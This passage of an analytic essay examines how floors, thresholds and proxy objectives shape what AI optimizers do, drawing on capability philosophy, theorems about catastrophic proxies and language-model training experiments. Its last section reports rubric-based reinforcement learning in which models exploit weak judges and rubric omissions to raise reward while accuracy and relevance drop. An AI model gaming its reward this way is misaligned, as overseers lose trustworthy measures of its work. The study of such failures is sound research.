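s_i^* &= \theta_i \quad \text{for every listed good } i \\
s_k^* &= b_k \quad \text{for every unlisted good } k
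\end{aligned}
$$

The proof uses the same exchange argument as before. If the best plan left an unlisted good above its lower bound, the system could lower that good slightly and use the freed resources to increase $m$. This would raise the objective without breaking any floor, so the plan could not have been the best. The same argument applies to a listed good above its floor. The best plan therefore leaves listed goods at their floors and unlisted goods at their lower bounds, so a floor has the same effect on the optimizer as a higher lower bound.

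In Neth's example, suppose the system maximizes happiness and someone adds a floor for beauty:

| Floor on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A floor of 2 lowers happiness by only a quarter of a unit and recovers most of the loss. Beauty sits exactly at its minimum, but the total of 6 is much closer to the best possible 6.64 than to 4.25. A world that started at $(3, 3)$ ends with the same total. The floor doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, although a floor of 4 is no better than one of 2 because it lowers happiness too much.

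This is a strong case for floors on the goods that have them. A third good, such as quiet, shows the limit. Call it $z$, let true utility be $x + y + z$, and raise the cost limit to make room for it:

$$2^x + 2^y + 2^z \le 30$$

The world starts with 3 of each good, for a total of 9. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends at $(4.81, 0, 0)$. With a floor that keeps beauty at its starting level of 3, it ends at $(4.39, 3, 0)$, for a total of 7.39. This is much more than 4.81, but people are still worse off than when they started.

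No other floor on beauty would solve the problem, because with quiet at zero the total cannot exceed 7.72 and so cannot return to 9. If the designers put floors of 3 on both beauty and quiet, the total rises to 9.81, out of a possible 9.97.

The same reasoning applies to any unlisted good for which Actual Balance holds. No set of floors on the other goods can stop the system from ending in a worse state than it started in. By the extension, the system drives the unlisted good to its lower bound, and by assumption every feasible state with the good at that level is worse than the starting state.

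Quiet falls to zero with or without the floor on beauty, so the floor did not cause that loss. But in the city that had to cut 30 units, floors made things worse for play. The extension doesn't cover that city, because the objective there included the rising trouble of closing playgrounds, which gave the system a reason to spare some of them.

The argument depends on the assumption that increasing any attribute uses more resources, so that cutting any good always frees resources the system can use for any other. The grant-funded playgrounds and the schooling that depends on play both violate this assumption. In those cases, cutting play doesn't always free resources for other goods, so some play survives.

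A correlation between the goods is not enough to protect the one left out. Neth shows that Theorem 1 still holds when the proxy counts one attribute in place of another that people care about, because the two have usually occurred together. The proof doesn't require people to value what the proxy counts, so the system still drives the attribute they care about to its lower bound. If cities with good schools have always had playgrounds too, that pattern protects play only if schooling depends on play. Otherwise, a strong enough optimizer will find the unusual plan that provides good schools without playgrounds.

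### Objectives that include everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when designers add the missing attributes to the objective. It considers *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute people care about but may weigh the attributes differently than people do. It counts a proxy as catastrophic to a given degree if true utility ends, on average, at or below a chosen level, whatever optimization method the system uses.

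Their result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the states from which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. When the range of feasible states is bounded, some tradeoff proxy lowers true utility to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier has utility that low. To prove this, Cross and colleagues construct, for any point on the frontier, a function that rewards every attribute and has its unique maximum at that point.

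In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy worse ingredients and serve more. One point on the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and optimizing some proxy that gives weight to both will select that point.

Neth's example contains a proxy of this kind. The function $20x + y$ gives weight to both happiness and beauty, but its maximum is at $(4.25, 0)$, the same point a system that ignored beauty would reach. The weights have to be badly wrong for this to happen. With $2x + y$, which gives happiness twice the weight of beauty, the system ends near $(3.74, 2.74)$, for a total of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible.

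A complete list of attributes is not sufficient, because the objective also has to weigh them sensibly. Floors help by removing the worst parts of the frontier. With a floor of 2 on both happiness and beauty, only the stretch between $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ remains, so no tradeoff proxy can take the total below 6, whatever its weights. This guarantee requires a floor on both goods.

Cross and colleagues also asked whether testing could detect a dangerous proxy. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People give the four possible settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes two trains crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1 is correct for three of the four settings, yet a system that optimizes it chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic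 proxy can pass any test that allows even one disagreement.

The result is worse for a world that varies continuously. Suppose a test requires the proxy to be within a small margin of true utility in all but a tiny fraction of cases. Some catastrophic proxy will pass, however strict the test is. This proxy matches true utility almost everywhere but has a spike at the worst possible state. The spike is so narrow that random sampling will almost never find it, but an optimizer will, because it searches for the state where the proxy is highest.

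These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues note that the results do not show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spike as not particularly natural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the probability, they would need an account of which value functions training tends to produce, which they do not have.

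There is also a more direct reply, which is that a proxy close to true utility everywhere loses little. Suppose that $\tilde U$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from $U$ in any state the system could choose. Let $p$ be the state that maximizes the proxy and $q$ the state that is really best. Then

$$U(p) \;\ge\; \tilde U(p) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \tilde U(q) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(q) - 2\varepsilon$$

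If the objective's error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the system loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it optimizes. The spike is a huge error in a tiny region, and $20x + y$ gives happiness twenty times its true weight, so neither error is small everywhere.

The error from leaving out a good depends on how much that good can add to the total. In Neth's example, beauty can add anything from 0 to 4.25. A proxy that counts happiness and adds a constant guess of 2.12 for beauty can be wrong by as much as 2.12, so the guarantee limits the loss to 4.25, and the actual loss is 2.40. If the omitted good could never add more than 0.1 and the proxy were right about everything else, the loss would be at most 0.1.

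This reply is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, since he holds that sympathy, boredom and consciousness each account for most of the value at stake. But it counts against the general idea that any omission is ruinous. How much is lost depends on how much the missing good could have contributed, which is a question about values that can't be settled by any of the theorems.

Floors make the condition for the guarantee easier to meet, because the proxy needs to be accurate only for plans that the floors allow. A floor on safety would exclude the railway crash even if the proxy gave it a value of 1. But the guarantee is of little use to the city, whose objective is to save money. Money saved does not even roughly approximate what residents value, and it is the only criterion for choosing among the plans that meet the floors.

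## Philosophical arguments about lists and thresholds

Philosophers debated which goods belong on a list, and how much of each is enough, long before anyone thought of giving such a list to an AI system. Nussbaum makes the best case for trusting a short list.

### Why Nussbaum's list is short

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum describes her thresholds as "a rather ample social minimum". A society that fails to bring everyone up to them is unjust, but one that succeeds may still owe people more. She lists a freedom only if a life without it would fall short of human dignity. Being able to get a basic education meets this condition, but being able to whistle *Yankee Doodle Dandy* while standing on one's head does not.

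Nussbaum expects some readers to doubt that play belongs on her list. She points to the many women who work at a job all day and then come home to housework and caring for children or aging relatives. Without leisure, they have less chance to find better work, take part in politics, stay healthy or keep friends. She adds that play is part of what makes a life worthwhile, whatever else it leads to.

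Nussbaum leaves everything that fails the test to ordinary politics, and losing much of it would do little harm. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she argues that the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is trivial, and that the freedom of industry to pollute is harmful beyond a certain point. Freedoms also limit one another. A city that protected all of them equally could never reduce noise, because doing so would restrict people's freedom to make it.

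She thinks a short list also leaves people of different religions and outlooks "lots of room to value other things". She words its items abstractly so that legislatures and courts can fill them in to suit their own country. A rule on free speech that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive for the United States. She has revised the list over the years and expects to do so again.

Two of the ten capabilities organize the others. *Practical reason* is the ability to form an idea of the good and plan one's life by it, and *affiliation* is the ability to live with other people and have their respect. According to *Creating Capabilities*, both must be present in how people get everything else. For example, someone who is well fed but has no say over her diet is being cared for like an infant.

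This is the basis of the protective view's main argument, that quiet doesn't need an entry on the list if the people who want it have the means to get it. A resident of the city who has practical reason can decide that quiet matters. With affiliation and a vote, she can organize her neighbors against the night deliveries.

### Goods that bring other goods with them

A second argument is that securing some goods tends to produce others. In *Disadvantage* (2007), the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a functioning *fertile* if it promotes other functionings. A *corrosive disadvantage* is the opposite, a deprivation that damages other areas of life.

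*Creating Capabilities* illustrates both ideas with Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who left an abusive husband. The violence had harmed her health, her emotional life, her relationships and her ability to plan. Later, a loan from SEWA, an organization for self-employed women, meant she didn't have to go back to him and helped her work, make friends and take part in politics. Nussbaum complains that Wolff and de-Shalit don't make clear whether the functioning or the capability is fertile, and notes that which ones are fertile differs from place to place. She still finds the idea useful for deciding where to spend scarce money first.

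Nearly all the benefits in Vasanti's story are on Nussbaum's list, so the story is better evidence that the listed goods support one another than that they support other goods. Suppose they do support other goods, and that in the city that maximizes output, each unit of schooling produces a fifth of a unit of play without using extra resources, because children who meet at school play together afterwards. A floor of 15 on schooling then also produces 3 units of play. The system has no reason to prevent this as long as the play uses no extra resources. But if the children play on land that the city could sell, the system gains by selling it, and the schooling floor doesn't prevent the sale.

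Corrosive disadvantage gives somewhat better protection. If noise ruins people's sleep and lost sleep ruins their health, the noise will eventually push their health below the minimum. The system then has to respond, though it may hand out sleeping pills if that is cheaper than moving the deliveries to the daytime. Data from public services can help show how often basic goods rise and fall together, but the pattern may differ under an optimizer, since it looks for ways to secure one good without the other whenever that serves its objective.

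Wolff and de-Shalit also argue that people need *capability security*, meaning that they can count on having a capability in the future. Vasanti's brothers had lent her money before SEWA did, but they could have demanded it back at any time or turned her out of the house. Nations often secure capabilities by writing them into constitutions that are hard to amend, although Nussbaum warns that this helps only if people can get to court and trust the judges. A number in an optimizer's instructions is usually much easier to change, and a resident exactly at the floor has nothing to fall back on if someone lowers the floor.

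### Sen's case against a fixed list

Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) explains why he never joined the search for a definitive list of capabilities. He objects to theorists fixing one list in advance for every society and every purpose. He accepts listing capabilities, and has often named ones that matter, such as being well nourished and being able to move about. He argues that the right list depends on its use, and that citizens can learn through public discussion that something belongs on it. His *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) compares a "fixed and final" list to a mausoleum.

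Nussbaum replies that people can have a just claim before their society recognizes it. If a country decides that girls need no education, their claim to it is no weaker. Public debate also needs people who state demands before most others accept them, as Gandhi and the early feminists did. She suspects that Sen already has a list, since he treats health, education and political liberty as central everywhere.

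Other philosophers have argued both sides. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure isn't neutral, because it assumes that deliberation is valuable. *Making capability lists* also favors a philosophically justified list over one produced by democratic deliberation. Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, rejects a definitive list but proposes five criteria for selecting capabilities, and uses them to draw up a list for studying gender inequality in Western societies.

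Sen and Nussbaum disagree less than they seem to, because Sen opposes a list that is complete and can never change, and Nussbaum's is neither. Both rely on people to notice when something important is missing and argue for adding it, but an optimizer acts on whatever list it has at the time. If the city's system closes the playgrounds in March and the council reviews the list in December, the children lose a summer. The council can rebuild a playground, but it cannot restore an old wood or a neighborhood whose residents have moved away. The harm from an omission therefore depends heavily on how often people review the list and whether the losses between reviews are reversible, which neither philosopher had much reason to discuss.

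Sen makes two further points that apply to floors even when the list is right. One is that people still have to weigh the listed capabilities against each other. An engineer who sets floors instead of weights is still using weights, namely the shadow prices described earlier, which nobody discussed in public.

Capabilities describe what people can achieve, not whether the process was fair. Given the same medical care, women tend to live longer than men. Someone who looked only at the capability to live a long life could therefore argue for giving men more care than women with the same illness, which Sen considers plainly unfair. Minimum thresholds can lead to the same result. Suppose the threshold is a life expectancy of 80 years for each sex, and that with equal care women live to 84 and men to 80. Women are four years above the threshold, so a system that minimizes spending will cut their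 care until they also live to 80. Nussbaum's list includes a rule against sex discrimination, as part of affiliation. That rule would prevent the cut only if it limited how the system distributes care, because the cut still leaves both groups at the minimum level of health.

*Envisioning Communities* sides with Sen on who should choose, and says that the people an AI project will affect should decide which capabilities it serves. Its example is COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, which promised a large gain for public health but threatened privacy. Which matters more depends on the liberties that people value most, and some groups had more to lose. The paper also rejects a single threshold under which a project is acceptable if it improves on the status quo overall. A project could meet that threshold regardless of who gets the benefits, and even if it violates basic rights. The threshold also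 relies on people's preferences without accounting for bad circumstances that may have shaped them. Setting a separate floor for each person takes into account who benefits and can reduce rights violations. It doesn't solve the problem with preferences if the engineers base the floors on what people say they want.

### How much is enough

Even if everyone agrees on the list, they may disagree about what a threshold implies. Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims about thresholds. The *positive thesis* is that it matters that people reach the threshold. The *negative thesis*, discussed earlier in connection with floors alone, is that further principles of distribution, such as equality, no longer apply once people have reached it. Casal finds the positive thesis much easier to defend. If a city where everyone has enough gives an entire windfall to its richest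 street, the negative thesis provides no grounds for complaint.

Roger Crisp, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), imagines a choice between giving fine wine to rich people and giving it to even richer ones. He sees no reason to favor the first group just because they have less, since neither group has needs that call for compassion.

*Creating Capabilities* leaves open how a society should treat inequalities above the minimum, so Nussbaum doesn't need the negative thesis that such inequalities don't matter. In some areas, the book holds that a minimum is not enough. Giving women half as many votes as men would be an insult even if half were enough, and very unequal schools may be unjust even if every child gets an adequate education. For housing, though, Nussbaum thinks dignity may require only that everyone has decent, ample housing.

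Constrained maximization is more extreme than the negative thesis. A philosopher who holds that thesis can still think better health is good for someone who already has enough, whereas constrained maximization gives the extra health no value of its own. Casal's criticism therefore applies more strongly to this design than to most of the philosophers she was writing about.

Richard Arneson objects in *Distributive Ethics and Basic Capability Equality* (2006) that any threshold is arbitrary. Health and education come in degrees, and it is hard to see why one point on the scale should matter morally in a way that the points just above and below it do not.

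Nussbaum replies that each country's political institutions should set the exact level. They should aim for one that is "aspirational but not utopian," high enough to make a nation try harder but not so high that no nation could reach it. Much of the law uses thresholds like this. No deep fact about driving makes 50 kilometers an hour the right speed limit in towns, but a town is still better off with a limit than without one.

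An arbitrary number does more damage in an optimizer, though. Most drivers don't care whether the speed limit is 50 or 51, and in most countries many people have much more schooling than the law requires, so the exact minimum doesn't affect them. But when a floor is binding, people get exactly the amount of schooling it sets. In the city that maximizes output, raising the floor from 15 to 16 gives residents exactly one more unit. In the city that had to cut 30 units, floors of 12 left play at 12.5 and floors of 16 left it at 2. Anyone who defends these floors needs a more specific reason for the number than a vague sense that people should have "enough".

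### Very small gains below the threshold

Arneson and other critics of lexical priority object that it lets a tiny improvement for someone below the threshold outweigh any loss, however large, to everyone above it.

For example, suppose that one resident has an illness that keeps her 10 units below the health floor. Treatment helps, but with diminishing returns, so that after the city has spent $m$ units of money on her,

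$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{10}{1+m}$$

The first 9 units reduce her shortfall from 10 to 1, and another 90 reduce it to 0.1. The shortfall never reaches zero, so a system with strict lexical priority spends everything the city has on her, leaving nothing for its other aims. Constrained maximization does no better, because no plan meets the floor.

A defender of thresholds can reply in several ways. London and Heidari let the minimums vary with a person's characteristics, so hers could be lower. This avoids the absurd result but weakens the guarantee for the people who most need it. Crisp gives priority to people below his threshold except when the benefits are trivial. This stops the spending at some point, but it requires a second line between trivial and serious benefits, and Arneson could ask why that line is where it is.

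When a society can't bring everyone above every threshold, Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* calls the choice tragic, because every option wrongs somebody, even if one is clearly better than the rest. She wants people to ask how they could avoid facing the same choice again. Poor parents in India often kept their children out of school because the family couldn't live without the children's wages. Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than those wages, and by Nussbaum's account the program nearly eliminated illiteracy in the state. India's Supreme Court later required the meal in all government schools.

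A good optimizer might have found the midday meal too. A schooling floor that is hard to meet gives it a reason to look for new options, which is a real advantage of floors. But the same search can turn up tutoring software that makes playgrounds unnecessary for schooling. Kerala's officials could see that feeding hungry children was good in itself, whereas the city's system ranks both the meal and the software by what they save.

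### A change of weight at the threshold

Liam Shields, in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), argues that our reasons to benefit a person *shift* once she has enough. They change in weight at the threshold, but they don't disappear above it and need not have absolute priority below it. In a simple version, an extra unit of health counts for much more below the threshold than above it.

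This gives a sensible answer about the sick resident. If the city gives each unit of her shortfall the same weight as 10 units of money, it spends 9 units on her and stops, because the tenth would reduce her shortfall by less than 0.1 units. The rest of the budget remains available for other people.

A shift would also change what happens in the city that had to cut 30 units, in the version where deeper cuts cost more. Instead of forbidding any level below 16 for the three listed goods, suppose the system adds a fixed penalty for each unit by which one of them falls short:

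| Penalty per unit below 16 | Level of each listed good | Level of play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 13.75 | 8.75 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 28 or more | 16 | 2 |

A penalty of 28 gives the same result as strict floors, because 28 is the shadow price of each floor. Smaller penalties let the listed goods fall a little below 16 and leave much more play. Someone has to choose the penalty, so Shields's view brings back the question of weights that floors seemed to avoid. But they would have to state the weights openly, which is close to what Sen asked for.

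Reasons to provide more of a good may persist above its threshold without affecting what an optimizer does. If the city that maximizes output also counts each unit of health above 15 as half a unit of output, it still stops at 15, because using its resources for output always adds more value. The shift doesn't help play in that city either, because play has no weight above or below any threshold. Shields was writing about goods that a theory of justice already counts.

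### From a constitution to an optimizer

Nussbaum's argument was about political institutions. When a government has to guarantee ten minimums, families, clubs, churches and shops still hold most of the land, money and free time, and supply most of the play and quiet that people enjoy. So the short list leaves people room to value other things only because they have the resources to pursue them.

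Of the four designs, the floors-alone design most resembles a constitution. In the city with 100 units of resources, it leaves 55 for the council and residents to spend as they like, so Nussbaum's case applies to it fairly well. Under constrained maximization, the system turns all 55 into output. Lexical priority does the same when the floors can be met, and when they can't, reducing the shortfalls can also use up the 55. Nussbaum's case doesn't apply to a weighted sum, which doesn't guarantee the minimums that residents are supposed to build on.

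Under constrained maximization, residents can keep their practical reason and still be unable to use it to look after play. Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* distinguishes *internal capabilities*, which are a person's developed abilities, from *combined capabilities*, which also include the outside conditions for using them. For example, a society can teach people to think critically and then punish them for speaking. Similarly, the city's system can leave residents able to plan an afternoon at the playground but with no playground to go to. They have the internal capability but lack the combined one, which is what Nussbaum wants governments to secure.

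The tenth capability on her list, control over one's environment, could rescue the argument. It includes being able to participate effectively in "political choices that govern one's life". If an optimizer makes those choices, effective participation has to include the power to overrule it. Residents with that power could order the optimizer to keep the playgrounds, so the other nine thresholds would matter less.

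This is probably the best version of the protective view, and it works even when the system maximizes something, but it depends heavily on what counts as participation. The floor on participation is binding, so the system saves money by allowing residents no more influence than the floor requires. If the engineers define the floor as the share of residents who vote, the system can meet it with well-attended elections for a council that has no say over land or deliveries.

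How much the system controls also matters. A program that schedules a few bus routes can't use up a city's resources, however hard it optimizes, and the families and clubs will carry on much as before. The comparison with a constitution gets weaker as the system's share of the land and the budget grows.

### Broad capabilities and how to measure them

A list of capabilities as broad as participation, practical reason and play might seem to leave very little out. A court could decide that constant noise violates the right to bodily health, or that people need some peace to plan their lives, without adding an eleventh item to Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum does something similar with privacy. It has no entry of its own, but *Creating Capabilities* includes it under affiliation, on the ground that health care is inadequate if it ignores people's need for privacy.

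To account for play, an optimizer needs a function $c_i(x)$ that returns the amount of play under each plan. Lundgard distinguishes the *measure* of a principle of justice, which is the type of benefit it distributes, from its *rule*, which is how it distributes that benefit. In these terms, a floor is a rule, and when the list is broad, most of the difficulty is in defining the measure.

Suppose the engineers measure play by the area of the city's playgrounds. The system can then satisfy the measure by building a large playground beside a motorway, where land is cheap. The measure leaves out whether the playground is safe, close to home and full of other children. These are now the unlisted goods, and the exchange argument from the previous section applies to them as it did to play.

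Capabilities are especially hard to measure because they are opportunities, and mostly only their use is visible. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum infers that people in Gujarat have political capabilities because many of them take part in politics, and she admits that it is hard to do anything else in practice. If turnout is the measure of the ability to vote, an optimizer can easily raise it by making voting compulsory. Nussbaum mentions that the American Amish support the right to vote but believe that taking part in politics is wrong, so compulsory voting would improve their score by making them violate their beliefs.

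Asking people whether they have a capability avoids some of these problems and creates others. Nussbaum points out that practical reason, as her list defines it, is a standard of critical thinking that many people's reasoning doesn't meet. Vasanti spent years in an abusive marriage before she left, and a survey during those years might have recorded that she had chosen her life. People also adjust their hopes to what they can get. *Creating Capabilities* says that a government hasn't provided capability security if it "bewitches people into believing they are secure when they are not". A system with a floor on reported security would have an incentive to do the same if persuading people were easier than protecting them.

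The meaning of a capability can also change. Ratti and Graves observe that social media have influenced what people consider a personal relationship, and thus their idea of affiliation. A system that supplied online contacts could appear to meet the minimum threshold for affiliation partly because it had lowered people's expectations of friendship.

Broad wording closes much of the gap when a court applies the list, because residents can bring a kind of harm that nobody foresaw and a judge can decide that the words cover it. With an optimizer, broad wording mostly moves the gap from the list to the measures. That is still an improvement, because a city with a bad measure of play at least has a playground, even if it is beside a motorway, and critics have something definite to complain about. But the same list of ten capabilities protects much less when a program applies it than when people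 do, and adding more broad capabilities won't fix that.

### What several thresholds can do about a runaway goal

O'Neill and co-authors argue for thresholds for a different reason, which is to prevent disasters like the one in philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment. In it, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. They blame such outcomes on optimization itself. They write that a paperclip disaster is "harder to imagine" if a system's task is to give everyone enough within environmental limits than if its task is to maximize GDP.

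They offer this as a judgment about what is easy to imagine, without a model or an experiment, but the reasoning is plausible. A system that has to meet several thresholds, none of which can substitute for another, has no single quantity to maximize without limit, and it can't let people starve to do better on something else.

Floors on a paperclip maximizer would provide only the second of these protections. The system would have to keep everyone alive, healthy and educated, which is a far better outcome than in Bostrom's story. It would then turn everything people didn't need for those minimums into paperclips, much as the output-maximizing city turns its spare units into output. Constrained maximization pushes one objective as far as the floors allow. O'Neill and co-authors want satisficing to avoid this, so their argument counts against the design.

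To support floors alone, their argument would still need a way to choose among the plans that meet the minimums. They come closest to offering one when they describe a future in which AI tools work out a range of policies that meet people's needs sustainably, and citizens deliberate and choose among them by direct democracy. They also prefer AI systems that people use as tools over systems that act on their own. In that arrangement, nobody has to tell the AI how much quiet is worth, because residents who want it can pick a plan that includes it. As in Nussbaum's argument for a short list, people make the remaining decisions and have the resources to carry them out.

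Their proposal also includes upper limits, which Nussbaum's list lacks. To illustrate the need for these limits, they imagine AI improving health, education and access to energy while making employment, equality and social cohesion worse. In the same scenario, AI reduces some environmental pressures but increases climate change and water use. The Doughnut chart would show these losses because it has an indicator for each of them, but it would not show a decline in something that has no indicator.

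For this reason, their proposed caps on data centers' energy use and on the computing power available for AI may do more for unlisted goods than their thresholds do. A cap leaves resources for play or quiet even if nobody thought to list them. If the city's system may use only 60 of the 100 units, it spends 45 on the floors and 15 on output, and the other 40 stay with the council and the residents, who can use them to build a playground.

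## Training experiments with thresholds and checklists

The theorems describe where an optimizer ends up if it runs until it can gain nothing more. Engineers usually stop training well before that, and the scores they train on contain errors. Experiments on language models are therefore a useful check on the predictions that a system stops at a binding floor and that unlisted goods decline. The goods in these experiments are qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness or accuracy, so the results are only indirect evidence about what would happen to people's health or schooling.

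### Stopping at the floor

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts toward the actions that score well. *Constrained* reinforcement learning adds a floor on a second score. The usual method gives the listed good a weight, called a multiplier, and adjusts it during training. If $c_t$ is the average level of the good at step $t$, $\theta$ is its floor and $\alpha$ is the size of each adjustment, then

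$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_t + \alpha\,(\theta - c_t)\bigr)$$

The multiplier rises while the good is below its floor and falls while the good is above it. It settles when the good is exactly at the floor, or drops to zero if the good would stay above the floor anyway. This process reaches complementary slackness by trial and error, and the final multiplier is the floor's shadow price.

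*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) applies the method to language models. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a score fitted to their choices serves as the reward. In the paper's main example, a model serves one population as well as it can while keeping the welfare of a second, protected group above a minimum, a constraint close to a capability threshold. The objective also penalizes drift from the original model.

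With the drift penalty, the system's choices change gradually as the multiplier rises. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and that A scores 0.3 higher on the objective, safety, and 0.2 lower on helpfulness, which has a floor. With the penalty set at 0.3, the system picks A 73% of the time when the multiplier is 0, 50% when it is 1.5 and 27% when it is 3. If the floor on helpfulness requires an even split, the multiplier settles at 1.5. In the linear city, by contrast, spending on health jumped from nothing to everything when the weight on health passed 1.

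Latham and Moharrami tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 74,000 training comparisons and 7,000 test comparisons. Each comparison records which of two answers is safer and which is more helpful. The system maximized safety while keeping average helpfulness at or above a floor. They set the floor 70% of the way from the system's starting average to the average it would reach by always picking the more helpful answer.

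| | Start | End of training | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (objective) | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |
| Helpfulness (floor at −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |

Helpfulness rose until it was within 0.0006 of its floor and stopped there, although the available answers allowed a higher average of about −0.545. On the test data it ended slightly above the floor. The multiplier no longer changes during testing, so the difference is probably due to the different questions.

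The system did what the mathematics predicts, but the experiment made this easy. For each question, the system chose between two ready-made answers, so it could not invent an answer that scored well on helpfulness but was useless in practice. Latham and Moharrami point out that both scores are learned estimates and don't measure anyone's real welfare. They report no third quality, so the experiment provides no evidence about unlisted goods.

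A floor on a score of this kind is also weak because comparisons can show that one answer is more helpful than another, but not whether either is helpful enough. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question leaves all the comparisons unchanged, yet it could lift the average above the floor, so someone has to decide separately what the scores mean. Similarly, a city that asked parents only which of two schools was better couldn't tell from their replies whether either was adequate. Comparisons can support a floor defined as an improvement on the starting point, but meeting that floor wouldn't guarantee that the answers are helpful enough.

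These floors also hold only on average. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, first require the harm score of every possible answer to stay at or below zero. This stricter problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so they follow earlier researchers and limit the average instead. Nine answers with a harm score of −1 can then offset a tenth with a score of 9. The paper contributes a way to train under such a limit with fewer resources, using two models instead of the usual three.

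Latham and Moharrami give a second algorithm that raises the floor by a margin equal to the possible error in the helpfulness score. The true average then meets the original floor with high probability, but the model does somewhat worse on the objective. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons cut it about in half.

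### How a rubric works as a reward

Most experiments that track unlisted qualities use checklists. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for answering one particular question, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not. With $g_k$ equal to 1 if criterion $k$ is met and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ its weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

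This is a weighted sum, so meeting several easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. But like a set of floors, it gives no extra credit for doing more than a criterion requires. It also leaves out some qualities, so it can be used to test how optimization affects them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward while moving away from what the reward was supposed to represent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric.

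A rise in the reward can be misleading because the judge makes mistakes or the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these causes with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in the training. When the panel and the training judge apply the same rubric to the same answer, they can disagree only about whether the answer meets the criteria. When the panel judges answers without the rubric, it can also penalize faults that no criterion mentions.

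### When the judge is wrong

Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% in both fields. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel members rejected the credit. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

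The weak judge's errors also affected results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

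Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The two judges made these errors in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

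Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the judges more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

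Floors would not correct such errors. A system would meet a floor on "asks where the patient lives" by mentioning regions, just as the city could meet a floor on play with a playground beside a motorway. Fan and Yoon's remedy gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer fulfils it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. It then counts only the lowest score. Together with other changes to the rubric and the training, this raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with an unchanged judge. The combined result doesn't establish how much the lowest-score rule contributed.

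### When the rubric leaves something out

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the original model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Excluding ties, these shares were 86% and 82%, and in 304 of the 432 remaining pairs, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

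The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

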